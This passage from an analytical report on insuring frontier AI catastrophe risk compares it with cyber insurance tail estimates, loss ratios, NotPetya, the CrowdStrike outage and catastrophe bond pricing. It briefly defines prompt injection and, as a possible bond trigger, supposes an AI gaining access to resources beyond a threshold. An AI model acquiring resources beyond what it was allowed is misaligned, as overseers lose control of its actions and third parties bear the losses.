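Central banks have warned that AI-linked assets could fall sharply. *AI 'Arms Race' Still Poses Global Stability Risk, BIS Chief Says* (Stirling, 2026) reports that the head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, thinks the AI boom could end in more damage than past crashes. A few days later, *Global Market AI Momentum Showing Signs of Vulnerability, BIS Says* (Jones, 2026) reported the bank's view that the rally in AI-linked shares showed growing signs of vulnerability. In its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) says that current valuations depend on very ambitious expectations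 for AI companies' earnings and that those companies are taking on more debt. The ECB considers investment funds, insurers and other non-bank institutions vulnerable to assets losing value together, although it says insurers and pension funds are coping with recent market volatility.

These warnings concern a fall in prices from any cause, including disappointing profits, so they aren't evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely. But even without a catastrophe, a crash would reduce the capital of an insurer of AI companies, and shareholders who had lost money might sue the companies' directors, leading to claims on D&O policies. An underwriter should therefore test at least two scenarios: a model failure that also causes a market crash, and a market crash with no model failure.

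## Checking the method against cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, malware, data breaches and computer failures. It is the closest existing test of how to price AI catastrophes, because the market is young, attackers adapt to their targets' defenses, and one flaw can harm thousands of policyholders at once. Unlike underwriters of frontier AI, cyber underwriters also have thousands of recorded losses to work from.

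### Whether the average cyber loss is finite

Even with those records, researchers disagree about whether the average cyber loss is finite. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used data from Advisen, a US company that collects reports of cyber events from the news, regulators and other sources. Of more than 132,000 events between 2008 and 2020, only 3,792 had both a dollar loss and details of the organization affected. The estimated tail index was mostly below 0.5, whatever the type of event or business sector, which implies an infinite average loss.

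*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that cyber risk meets a necessary condition for being insurable. It used 208,037 complaints to the Gendarmerie, the French police force that covers rural areas and the outskirts of cities, and estimated an index of 1.24, which gives a finite average and an infinite variance. The earlier estimates that Chen and Wang collected, 0.6 to 0.7, lie between the two.

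| | Malavasi and colleagues | Dacorogna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost money | Organizations, mostly in the US | Mostly individuals in France |
| Losses with a stated amount | 3,792 | 60,985 |
| Median loss | $530,000 for a malicious data breach | €522 |
| Estimated tail index | Mostly below 0.5 | 1.24 |

At an index of 1.24, a loss ten times larger is 17 times less likely. At 0.5, it is only three times less likely.

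Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Fraud made up 87.5% of the French complaints of €500 or more, and a person can't lose more to fraud than they own or can borrow. The largest French loss was about €8 million. A company can lose far more, because it may have to stop work and compensate millions of customers.

Advisen's reliance on public reports may also make the tail look heavier than it is, since large losses are more likely to become public. If a loss 100 times larger than another is ten times as likely to be in the database, a true tail index of 1 would look like 0.5.

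The methods differ too. A tail index describes only the largest losses, so the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. Dacorogna and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the starting point, €9,999, which left 3.4% of the losses in the tail. For malicious breaches, Malavasi and colleagues fitted their tail model to 619 of 719 losses (86%), starting at about $26,000. Including so much of the middle of a distribution can make its tail look heavier. When Malavasi and colleagues tested models on all 719 breaches, a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted well, and the standard tail model did not.

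The French estimate of 1.24 is also less certain than it looks. Dacorogna and colleagues estimated the index from the same large losses in two other ways. One was maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. The other was the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the largest losses exceed the logarithm of the starting point.

| Method | Tail index | 95% range |
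|---|---|---|
| Their algorithm | 1.24 | 1.21 to 1.26 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.02 | 0.97 to 1.08 |
| Hill estimator | 1.04 | 0.73 to 1.82 |

Two of the three ranges include values that imply an infinite average. The algorithm's narrow range accounts for chance variation in the data but not for the choice of method.

Dacorogna and colleagues preferred their algorithm because it fitted the most extreme losses best, although it fitted less extreme ones less well. In the data, the value-at-risk at 99.5%, the level Solvency II uses, was 25 times the average loss. In the fitted model it was only 13 times, so an insurer that relied on the model would hold about half the capital it would hold based on the data.

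### How the estimator changes the premium

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) returned to the Advisen data in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* to see how the choice of tail estimator affects the premium. They first compared several standard estimators in each business sector, and almost every estimate was below 0.6.

Some of these estimates are not credible. For finance and insurance companies, maximum likelihood gave an index of 0.107 for a Pareto distribution starting at the smallest recorded loss, which was $10. That distribution would put 14% of losses above $1 billion, or more than 140 of the sector's 1,027, but the largest loss was $460 million.

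Peters and colleagues then used a trimmed version of the Hill estimator, which leaves out the exact size of the few largest losses. They distrusted these figures because billion-dollar losses are often rounded, and a court may award a sum that nobody ever pays in full. They also calculated the most that a risk-averse company worth $1 billion would pay for cover of up to 10% of its wealth.

| Sector | Largest fall in the premium after trimming | Untrimmed premium ÷ trimmed premium |
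|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 86% | 7 |
| Administrative and support services | 93% | 14 |
| Information | 99.3% | 143 |
| Professional services | 99.5% | 200 |
| Public administration | 99.6% | 250 |

In the first two sectors, trimming changed the estimated average loss from infinite to finite. In the other three, the tail remained heavy, and the estimates still depended on how many losses the researchers trimmed and where they started the tail. The widest gap is as large as the one between the cheapest and most expensive premium principles for the 0.01% version of Example A, even though the pricing rule here stayed the same.

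If cyber losses followed a Pareto distribution, trimming would leave the estimated index the same on average. Changes this large suggest that the biggest records are wrong or that the losses don't follow a Pareto distribution. An underwriter can't tell which from the estimates alone, and discarding the biggest losses is dangerous when the policy is meant to cover them. Investigating the 20 largest claims individually would probably improve the price more than trying another estimator.

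Correlation mattered much less. For a portfolio covering all five sectors, four ways of estimating the correlation between them gave quarterly premiums within 8% of each other. Pooling the sectors increased risk, as theory predicts for very heavy tails. The portfolio's value-at-risk was 1.3 to 1.9 times the weighted average for the separate sectors.

Cyber risk is insurable in practice, though results like these can make it look uninsurable. Malavasi and colleagues calculated that an insurer covering malicious breaches at one $1 billion company would need more than 485 million times that company's wealth. But the policy in their example paid at most $100 million per loss, so its expected payment was finite. Large companies buy that much cyber cover, usually in layers from several insurers.

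### Loss ratios since 2017

Insurers have mostly made money on cyber despite uncertainty about the largest losses. Trout gives a US loss ratio of 32.4% for 2017 (premiums were 3.1 times claims) and describes 40% to 60% as the usual target. Losses varied widely between insurers, but among those writing the largest and most complex policies from 2015 to 2017, only the worst 5% had claims above their premiums. Even the worst loss ratios rarely exceeded about 130%, and the insurers that had them usually recovered within one or two years.

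The first serious test was ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It pushed the US loss ratio to about two thirds in 2020 and 2021. Insurers raised prices sharply in response. US cyber premiums grew from less than $3 billion in 2020 to $7.25 billion in 2023 (Business Insurance, *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*). Part of this growth came from new customers.

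Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the COVID-19 pandemic, which insurers had not foreseen, and notes that loss ratios later returned to their earlier level. This is only partly reassuring, because a cyber insurer has to pay for an attack whether or not a pandemic made it more likely, and AI catastrophes may also have causes missing from the underwriter's model.

The market has since weakened. The loss ratio rose by 4.3 percentage points to 53.0% in 2025, according to *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the ratio had not exceeded 50% since the ransomware losses, yet prices fell in early 2026 for the eighth consecutive quarter. The figures come from AM Best, which rates insurers' finances.

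Most of the increase in reported premiums in 2025, from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, came from one insurer moving existing business to a US company, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). The number of US claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the insurer's average claim nearly doubled in size for large businesses but stayed stable for small ones.

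The official figures also leave out some of the biggest risks. Many large companies with good security now insure themselves partly or entirely through captives, which are insurers they own, and regulators' cyber data exclude this cover. A model developer that insured itself this way would keep its losses out of the data available to other underwriters.

### Whether the price includes a catastrophe

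Years of acceptable loss ratios are weak evidence that insurers charge enough for a catastrophe. Trout lists a 2023 estimate that insurers have a 1-in-250 chance in any year of losing more than $30 billion to a US cyber catastrophe. Thirty billion dollars is four times the 2025 US cyber premium. At that rate, the nine years from 2017 to 2025 had a 96% chance of passing without such a loss, so an insurer that charged nothing for it would probably have looked as competent as one that priced it correctly.

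The capital method gives a rough estimate of how much capital the current price could support. Suppose expenses take an illustrative 30% of the $7.5 billion premium and claims take 53%. The remaining 17%, or about $1.3 billion, could pay investors 8% on $16 billion of capital. This is about half of the $30 billion catastrophe loss.

That doesn't prove cyber insurance is too cheap. The capital behind insurers' fire and motor policies also supports their cyber policies, and Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. But further price cuts would leave even less to pay for a catastrophe, especially if the same event caused losses on an insurer's other policies.

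### NotPetya and the war exclusion

The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion and treats that year's low loss ratio as evidence that insurers had priced such events successfully.

The arithmetic does not support this reading. For $3 billion of claims to fit within a 32.4% loss ratio, premiums would have to be at least $9.3 billion, more than the US cyber premium even in 2025. Most of the cost must therefore have been claimed under policies other than the US cyber policies counted in that ratio. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which was silent cover of the kind that many businesses now have for AI.

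Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that the exclusion required military action. The two sides settled in January 2024. Lloyd's had told its insurers to write clearer exclusions into standalone cyber policies from the end of March 2023. The new wording had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and to set out how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible.

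Underwriters who rely on an exclusion should price the chance that it fails. Suppose the policy in the 1% version of Example A excludes state-backed attacks, every catastrophe would be state-backed, and courts would reject the exclusion 30% of the time. The expected loss is then $3 million a year, rather than the zero it would be if courts always upheld the exclusion.

Similar disputes over AI seem likely. If a government's hackers used a commercial model to attack a power grid, the insurer would have to prove who the hackers were, and perhaps what the model contributed. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream models for now. They add that claims staff can't enforce this exclusion without logs and details of the model's training, which staff need to trace an error to its source.

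### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by releasing a faulty software update. Trout gives early estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion for the insured losses. Even the higher figure is about 10% of the nearly $15 billion that insurers worldwide collected in cyber premiums that year, and prices did not rise much afterward.

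For an AI underwriter, the outage is a closer comparison than NotPetya because a trusted supplier sent the same defect to many customers at once, and the customers' own precautions did little to prevent it. But the owner of a crashed computer notices and starts repairing it immediately, while a faulty model update could produce plausible mistakes for weeks, and businesses might act on thousands of them before anyone noticed. The outage therefore gives some evidence about how many policies one supplier can affect, but much less about how large each AI claim would be.

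### How insurers coped without knowing the tail

Cyber insurers have limited their losses mainly through contract terms. Businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues, and insurance covers 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. Trout also credits the market's profits partly to exclusions and to sublimits, which are lower limits for particular kinds of loss.

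Example B shows why a limit can matter more than the dispute over the tail. The table uses a tail index of 1.24 from the French estimate and 0.5 for the Advisen data.

| Limit | Expected loss, index 1.24 | Expected loss, index 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | 1 |
| $1 billion | $5.5 million | $10.6 million | 1.9 |
| $10 billion | $7.6 million | $38 million | 5 |
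| $100 billion | $8.7 million | $124 million | 14 |

The choice makes no difference to a $25 million policy, as with the earlier pair of indices. A cautious loading could cover the error at $1 billion, but no ordinary loading would cover it at $100 billion.

Repricing every year was the insurers' other main protection. It worked after 2020 because ransomware claims arrived quickly and most insurers survived them. It works less well for claims by third parties, such as customers suing over stolen data. These take longer to settle, so an insurer may sell several more years of policies before it learns what the first year cost. AM Best says such claims are rising.

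### Whether insurers made their customers safer

Insurers can also reduce losses by requiring better security, but critics doubt that cyber insurers have done much of this. Trout discusses an argument by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, based on cyber insurers' record, that insurers will struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company. Premiums would instead depend heavily on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry. A careful company would then pay much the same as a careless one, so the premium would give neither much reason to improve. Other critics of insurers as private regulators say that insurers underprice risk to win customers and encourage box-checking.

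Trout and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They report that cyber insurers kept their incident data to themselves and struggled to agree on minimum security requirements. Major insurers didn't form a company to share data until 2021. When prices are falling, an insurer that insists on better security can lose customers to a less demanding competitor.

The main evidence that insurers can make their customers safer is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many insurers now refuse to sell cyber cover without it. Trout and colleagues argue that requiring it earlier could have reduced the surge in ransomware. If so, the requirement does make customers safer, but insurers introduced it too late to prevent the losses from that surge.

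The fall in loss ratios after 2021 could reflect higher prices rather than safer customers. An insurer paying $67 in claims for every $100 of premium can reduce its loss ratio to about 45% by raising prices by half, even if no customer becomes safer. A better test would compare attack rates at similar companies with and without the protections insurers require. It would also have to account for security-conscious companies, which may be more likely to buy insurance.

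Trout replies to the critics that even a crude premium can reduce harm. If the premium rises with the scale of a company's operations, the company has a reason to do less of the risky activity, though not to do it more carefully. For AI, a premium based on usage might slow the deployment of a dangerous system without rewarding developers for better testing.

Insurers could also make AI cover conditional on specific protections. Trout suggests defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Trout and colleagues suggest limiting each agent to the tools and data it needs. Deployers could adopt both measures now, and an insurer could check them without having to measure a model's overall safety, which is harder.

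### Where the comparison breaks down

The methods that protected cyber insurers are better suited to deployers than to developers. A deployer's policy can have a low limit, its routine claims will appear within a few years, and its insurer can raise the price after heavy losses. Cyber insurers faced NotPetya, ransomware and the CrowdStrike outage in turn, and after each they still had enough capital to change their prices and contracts.

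A developer's first catastrophic claim might be too large for an insurer to make up by raising prices afterward. An insurer that charged $30 million for the 1% version of Example A and then had to pay would have a loss ratio of more than 3,300%, compared with about 130% for the worst cyber insurers in 2015 to 2017. It would need 33 years of premiums to recover the payment, before expenses. If it raised the price by half after the claim, it would still need 22 years.

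Cyber insurers are also exposed to frontier AI through the policies they already sell. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch expects AI to make attacks more frequent and, in the near to medium term, to help people find software flaws faster than companies can fix them. An insurer that sells both cyber and AI cover should therefore add up its losses on both when it estimates the cost of a single model failure. Separate limits don't reduce that total, because one incident could exhaust the limits of many customers' cyber policies and many others' AI policies.

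## Checking the price against catastrophe reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Cyber insurers' published results combine routine claims with rare disasters, so it is hard to tell from them how much insurers charge to cover disasters alone. Prices for catastrophe reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own worst years, are a better guide. Some of this reinsurance takes the form of catastrophe bonds, whose investors see a modeled expected loss before they agree on a price. An underwriter can compare the loading in those prices with the loadings calculated for Example A using the premium principles.

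### How catastrophe models work

A catastrophe model makes up for a short claims history by simulating a long one. For hurricanes, modelers generate tens of thousands of years of storms. They calculate the wind speed at each insured building, convert it into damage using engineering data and past claims, and apply each policy's deductible and limit. Earthquake models do the same with faults and ground shaking.

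The result is an insured loss for each simulated year. In a run of 50,000 years, the average of these losses is the expected annual loss, and the 500th largest is the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year. Ranking all the years by loss gives the whole survival function, which modelers call an exceedance curve.

Verisk's *Modeling Insured Catastrophe Losses* estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide. Actual losses in 2025 were about $107 billion. The gap doesn't prove the model wrong, because a few terrible years raise the average above the losses in most years. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) says that the 2025 losses, including the Los Angeles fires, were within the modeled range. But Verisk sells these models, and losses can easily fall within a range that wide.

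Only some of the steps have an AI counterpart.

| Step | Hurricanes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate events | Storms based on more than a century of records | Scenarios with probabilities from expert judgment |
| Measure intensity | Wind speed at each building | No agreed scale |
| Record what is exposed | Location, construction and value of each building | Each policyholder's model, cloud company and agent permissions, which insurers could collect but mostly don't |
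| Convert intensity into damage | Curves fitted to claims and engineering tests | Nothing for catastrophes, some test data for routine errors |
| Apply the contract | Deductibles, limits and exclusions | The same arithmetic |
| Rank the annual losses | Exceedance curve | The same arithmetic, including any errors from earlier steps |

Cyber risk is an intermediate case. Intelligent Insurer's *Potential for risk diversification in cyber ILS and cat bond market* describes a model from the company CyberCube that simulates 50,000 years of widespread cyber events. Such a model can therefore be built for a digital catastrophe, but too few large events have occurred to check it against.

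Even hurricane modelers disagree about frequency. Lane (2026), in *Good News, Bad News and Old News*, explains that from 2006 hurricane bonds came with two expected losses, one for normal Atlantic temperatures and one for a warm phase. Each was the product of two numbers:

Expected loss = chance of any loss × average loss if there is one

In 2006, the warm version raised the first number by almost 25% but barely changed the second. By 2025, that increase had shrunk to 9.2%. In the AI catastrophe forecasting tournament, by contrast, the specialists' annual probability was about six times the superforecasters'.

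### What a catastrophe bond pays

An insurer that wants cover through a catastrophe bond is called the sponsor. It arranges for a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction, to issue the bond. The vehicle holds the investors' money as collateral in safe assets such as Treasury bills. Investors receive the interest on those assets plus a spread, which the sponsor pays. If the trigger event occurs, the sponsor takes some or all of the collateral. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond matures, typically after two or three years.

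The spread is the premium as a percentage of the limit, and the part above the expected loss is the market's loading.

Mangrove, a Florida home insurer, sold a bond of this kind in May 2026. According to *Mangrove secures upsized $111m of reinsurance from debut Buttonwood Re cat bond*, from the trade publication Artemis, one $25 million tranche (a separately priced part of the bond) has an expected loss of 1.10% and pays a spread of 5%. Mangrove pays $1.25 million a year for cover with an expected loss of $275,000, so the multiple is 4.5.

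### Multiples in 2025 and 2026

The average multiple on new bonds fell from 3.54 in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.44 in the fourth, according to Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), and to 2.29 by the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The reports average multiples by spread, so the last column divides each spread by its multiple to give a rough expected loss.

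| Quarter | Spread | Average multiple | Approximate expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2% to 4% | 2.58 | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 4% to 6% | 2.15 | 1.9% to 2.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 6% to 8% | 2.32 | 2.6% to 3.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 8% to 10% | 5.34 | 1.5% to 1.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 10% to 12% | 2.53 | 4.0% to 4.7% |
| Q4 2025 | Above 12% | 2.07 | Above 5.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1% to 3% | 2.45 | 0.4% to 1.2% |
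| Q2 2026 | 3% to 5% | 2.47 | 1.2% to 2.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 5% to 7% | 2.47 | 2.0% to 2.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 7% to 9% | 2.33 | 3.0% to 3.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 9% to 11% | 2.57 | 3.5% to 4.3% |
| Q2 2026 | Above 11% | 1.97 | Above 5.6% |

The 5.34 comes from only three tranches, two of which were probably cyber bonds. Elsewhere the multiple looks almost flat, partly because the sorting groups bonds that have a low expected loss and a high multiple with riskier bonds that pay the same spread. Across individual bonds, the multiple falls more steeply as expected loss rises. In the second quarter of 2026, some tranches with an expected loss below 1% had multiples above 10, while the riskiest tranche, with an expected loss of 13.09%, paid a spread of 26%, a multiple of 2.

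### Example A at market prices

Mangrove's bond is useful for testing the premium principles because its four tranches cover the same company's hurricane losses at different levels of risk. The table uses the parameters from Example A for each tranche.

| Modeled expected loss | Spread paid | Standard deviation | Proportional hazard | Wang, λ only | Wang, λ and Student-t | Full collateral at 8% |
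|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.59% | 8.0% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| 1.71% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| 1.10% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| 0.13% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 8.1% |

The proportional hazard rule comes closest to market prices for the first three tranches, even though its parameter wasn't fitted to them. The calculation assumes that investors in each tranche lose either everything or nothing. Real investors can lose part of their money, so the calculation slightly overstates the price under every rule except full collateral.

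The tranche with a 0.13% expected loss pays a spread of about 6%, which is 46 times that loss. Only pricing with full collateral gives a multiple close to this. The tranche covers Mangrove's total hurricane losses over a year rather than the loss from one storm. Investors may doubt the model's estimate for this kind of cover, or they may refuse to tie up money for a spread of 1%. Another bond sold that quarter paid 1.95%, so the 6% spread doesn't reflect a general minimum.

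On the normal scale, the first three tranches imply λ values of 0.54, 0.60 and 0.65, and the last implies 1.46. No single λ fits all four, which agrees with Wang's finding for older bonds.

Extending the pattern of the first three tranches to an expected loss of 1% gives a spread of about 4.7%. That would mean a premium of about $47 million for the 1% version of Example A, which is within the rules' range of $30 million to $89 million. For the 0.1% version, the closest comparison is the 0.13% tranche, whose 6% spread would mean a premium of about $60 million, while most of the rules gave $10 million or less.

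The 8% return on capital used earlier looks too high for hurricane risk. After expected losses, Mangrove's investors earn 4% to 6% on their collateral, in addition to interest.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Cyber catastrophe bonds provide the nearest market price for a digital catastrophe. Insurers issued 13 of them between 2023 and the end of 2025, when $1.255 billion was outstanding. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) lists the early ones, and Artemis reported the later prices in *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far* and other articles. Most of the bonds have an indemnity trigger, so they pay according to the sponsor's own losses.

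| Issued | Sponsor | Size | Trigger | Modeled expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2023 | Beazley, three private bonds | Over $70 million in total | Own losses, one event | Not published | Not published | – |
| November 2023 | AXIS | $75 million | Own losses, one event | – | – | 5 to 10.3 |
| December 2023 | Chubb | $150 million | Own losses, one event | 1.39% | About 9.3% | 6.7 |
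| December 2023 | Swiss Re | $50 million | Losses across the industry | – | – | 5 to 10.3 |
| December 2023 to September 2024 | Beazley, three bonds | $140 million, $160 million and $210 million | Own losses, one event | 1.15% on average | 12.25% on average | 10.7 |
| April 2024 | Hannover Re | $13.75 million | Length of a cloud outage | – | – | – |
| 2025 | Hannover Re | $20 million | Length of a cloud outage | – | – | – |
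| Late 2025 | Beazley, tranche A | $140 million | Own losses, one event | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Late 2025 | Beazley, tranche B | $100 million | Own losses, one event | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Late 2025 | Beazley, tranche C | $60 million | Own losses, one event | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Late 2025 | Chubb | $150 million | Own losses, whole year | 1.57% | 8.5% | 5.4 |

For AXIS and Swiss Re, the table gives the range that Artemis reported for all cyber bonds in the last quarter of 2023.

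At Beazley's late-2025 prices, the 1% version of Example A would cost about $78 million. Beazley's investors earn 6% to 9% on their collateral after expected losses, so the illustrative 8% suits cyber risk much better than hurricane risk.

People in the market disagree about whether investors still charge extra because cyber bonds are new. In Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, executives at Gallagher Securities, which arranges such bonds, say this premium has disappeared. The rating agency AM Best is more cautious and thinks the fall in multiples may be due more to sponsors' openness about their portfolios and models, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

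Comparing market averages exaggerates the price difference between cyber bonds and other catastrophe bonds. Cyber bonds had an average multiple of 6.49 in late 2025, against 2.44 for all catastrophe bonds, but they had lower expected losses, which usually mean higher multiples. At the same expected loss, Beazley's two riskier tranches pay roughly one and a half times the spread on Mangrove's hurricane tranches. Some of that gap is due to the fall in market prices between the two deals.

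An underwriter could use these prices as a starting point for AI, but the market behind them is tiny. A $1 billion bond for Example A would be almost as large as all the cyber bonds outstanding at the end of 2025 combined. New deals have also been scarce. In Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), Brittany Baker of CyberCube says insurers had less need for bonds because conventional reinsurance had become so cheap. By September 2026, the year's only cyber bond was a renewal of Hannover Re's cloud-outage cover. Evans (2026), in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, reported a new offering in November.

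### Prices after a disaster

The price of the same risk can more than double after a disaster. The average new catastrophe bond had a multiple of 2.23 in the second quarter of 2021. Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, and the multiple was 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023 and 6.87 in the third. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market expected total return just 6% for 2026* (2026) dates this period of high reinsurance prices from Ian. The storm wasn't the whole cause, though, since the multiple was already at least 3 in the second quarter of 2022.

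The usual explanation is scarce capital, as in the market model behind the Wang transform. Insurers also want more cover after a disaster, and high prices take time to attract new investors. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, reports that wider spreads after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 brought more investors into the market. Aon's *ILS Becomes ‘Foundational Reinsurance Capital’ as Sector Reaches New Heights* (2026) puts capital from such investors at a record $144.5 billion by June 2026. By then, the average multiple had fallen almost to its 2021 level. Prices were still soft in November, when the insurer Hamilton raised $300 million at a lower spread than it had first offered (Willard, 2026, *Hamilton secures upsized $300m Easton Re 2027-1 cat bond at reduced pricing*).

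Doubt about the models can produce the same pattern, because investors who decide after a storm that the true expected loss is twice the modeled loss will demand a higher spread.

In either case, a λ fitted to one year's prices can mislead. The table shows the λ that gives each quarter's average multiple for an all-or-nothing bond with an expected loss of 2.5%, and the price of Example A at that λ.

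| Second quarter of | Average multiple | λ | Example A at 1% | Example A at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.23 | 0.37 | $25 million | $0.40 million |
| 2023 | 4.82 | 0.79 | $62 million | $1.7 million |
| 2025 | 3.14 | 0.54 | $37 million | $0.75 million |
| 2026 | 2.29 | 0.38 | $26 million | $0.42 million |

An underwriter who fitted λ in 2023 would charge 2.4 times as much for the 1% version as one who fitted it in 2026, and four times as much for the 0.01% version. Hurricanes and the supply of capital would cause the difference, not anything about AI.

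An insurer that has to raise capital this year needs this year's λ, but a regulator writing a rule to last a decade should average λ over a whole price cycle. In *ILS Total Returns 2026*, Lane and Beckwith (2025) found that two earlier periods of low prices each lasted about four years and that periods of high prices tend to last two or three, so the average needs at least six or seven years of data. They also found that multiples at the end of 2025 were at or below the bottom of their range for the previous 25 years, which makes 2026 a poor year to use alone.

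If a first AI catastrophe made cover more expensive, a three-year bond would protect a developer from the increase until the bond matured, unless the catastrophe had used up the collateral.

### A catastrophe bond for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. Each developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge tied to its score in a new "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent assessment of its safety practices. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a license. Reti co-founded a startup that measures AI risk, so he could benefit commercially from such a market.

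They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6:

Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The formula adds the expected loss separately, so the coupon is five to seven times the expected loss by the measure used for other bonds. That is close to current cyber prices. Beazley's riskiest tranche, for example, has an expected loss of 2.05% and pays 10.5%, about five times as much.

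If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would fund the coupons on $350 million to $500 million of cover. The upper figure is a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence.

The safety incentive would be small at first. With $100 million of cover, a developer that improved its score enough to cut its coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. With $1 billion of cover per developer, the saving would be $40 million a year, which might justify some extra testing.

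There is a precedent for linking a bond's cost to safety. GARP describes a $600 million bond in North Carolina that rewards work to reduce storm damage. But while engineers know how a stronger roof affects storm losses, nobody has shown how much a better score on an AI safety test reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

Reti and Weil consider court awards, measurable events and total AI losses across the industry as possible triggers for a catastrophe bond. In the second quarter of 2026, 81% of new catastrophe bonds by value had payouts based on the sponsor's own losses. For a developer, those losses would mostly be court awards, which could arrive years after the bond was due to mature. Merck's insurance dispute over the NotPetya cyberattack, for example, ended more than six years after the attack. Investors would charge for having their money locked up while claims were settled.

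A bond triggered by a measurable event would pay sooner. Hannover Re's bonds already pay when a major cloud provider's service is down for long enough, and a similar bond could cover an outage at a model provider. That bond would pay nothing if a model that was running normally helped criminals attack a power grid. Reti and Weil's example of a trigger, an AI gaining access to resources above some threshold, is closer to the danger, but someone would have to establish what the AI controlled, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

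An industry-wide trigger needs a neutral body to add up the losses. Swiss Re's cyber bond relies on the data company PERILS for this. PERILS or a competitor could do the same for AI, but it would also have to decide which losses AI had caused. Pain found that differing definitions of events and exclusions were already a problem for cyber bonds.

The 2% expected loss is an assumption. Reti and Weil suggest that evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute could supply the material for a safety index. Those organizations test what models can do and how they behave, which is different from estimating the annual chance of a $500 million loss. Trout and colleagues call for specialist firms to develop AI catastrophe scenarios and accumulation models. Without a model of the expected loss, investors can't tell whether a coupon adequately compensates them for the risk. A 12% coupon would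 be 24 times the true expected loss if that loss were 0.5%, but only 2.4 times if it were 5%.

Weak demand for a bond would be shaky evidence that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed, although Reti and Weil argue that it would suggest this. Investors might reject a bond because its trigger was vague. A lack of bonds can also have nothing to do with investors, who in 2026, by Baker's account, wanted more cyber bonds than insurers were offering.

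Investors buy catastrophe bonds in large part because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. Reti and Weil accept that an AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI companies' shares. The developer would still receive its payment because the collateral would be safe in Treasury bills, but investors would lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time. Pain reports that fear of such combined losses already makes investors cautious about cyber bonds.

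The Wang transform gives a rough idea of the extra cost. Beazley's riskiest tranche implies a λ of 0.79, which would give a coupon of 10.3% on an expected loss of 2%. If investors added 0.25 to λ for the link with the stock market, the product of a correlation of 0.5 and a market price of risk of 0.5, the coupon would rise to 15.5%, above the top of Reti and Weil's range. The true increase could be smaller, since cyber prices may already include some of this charge.

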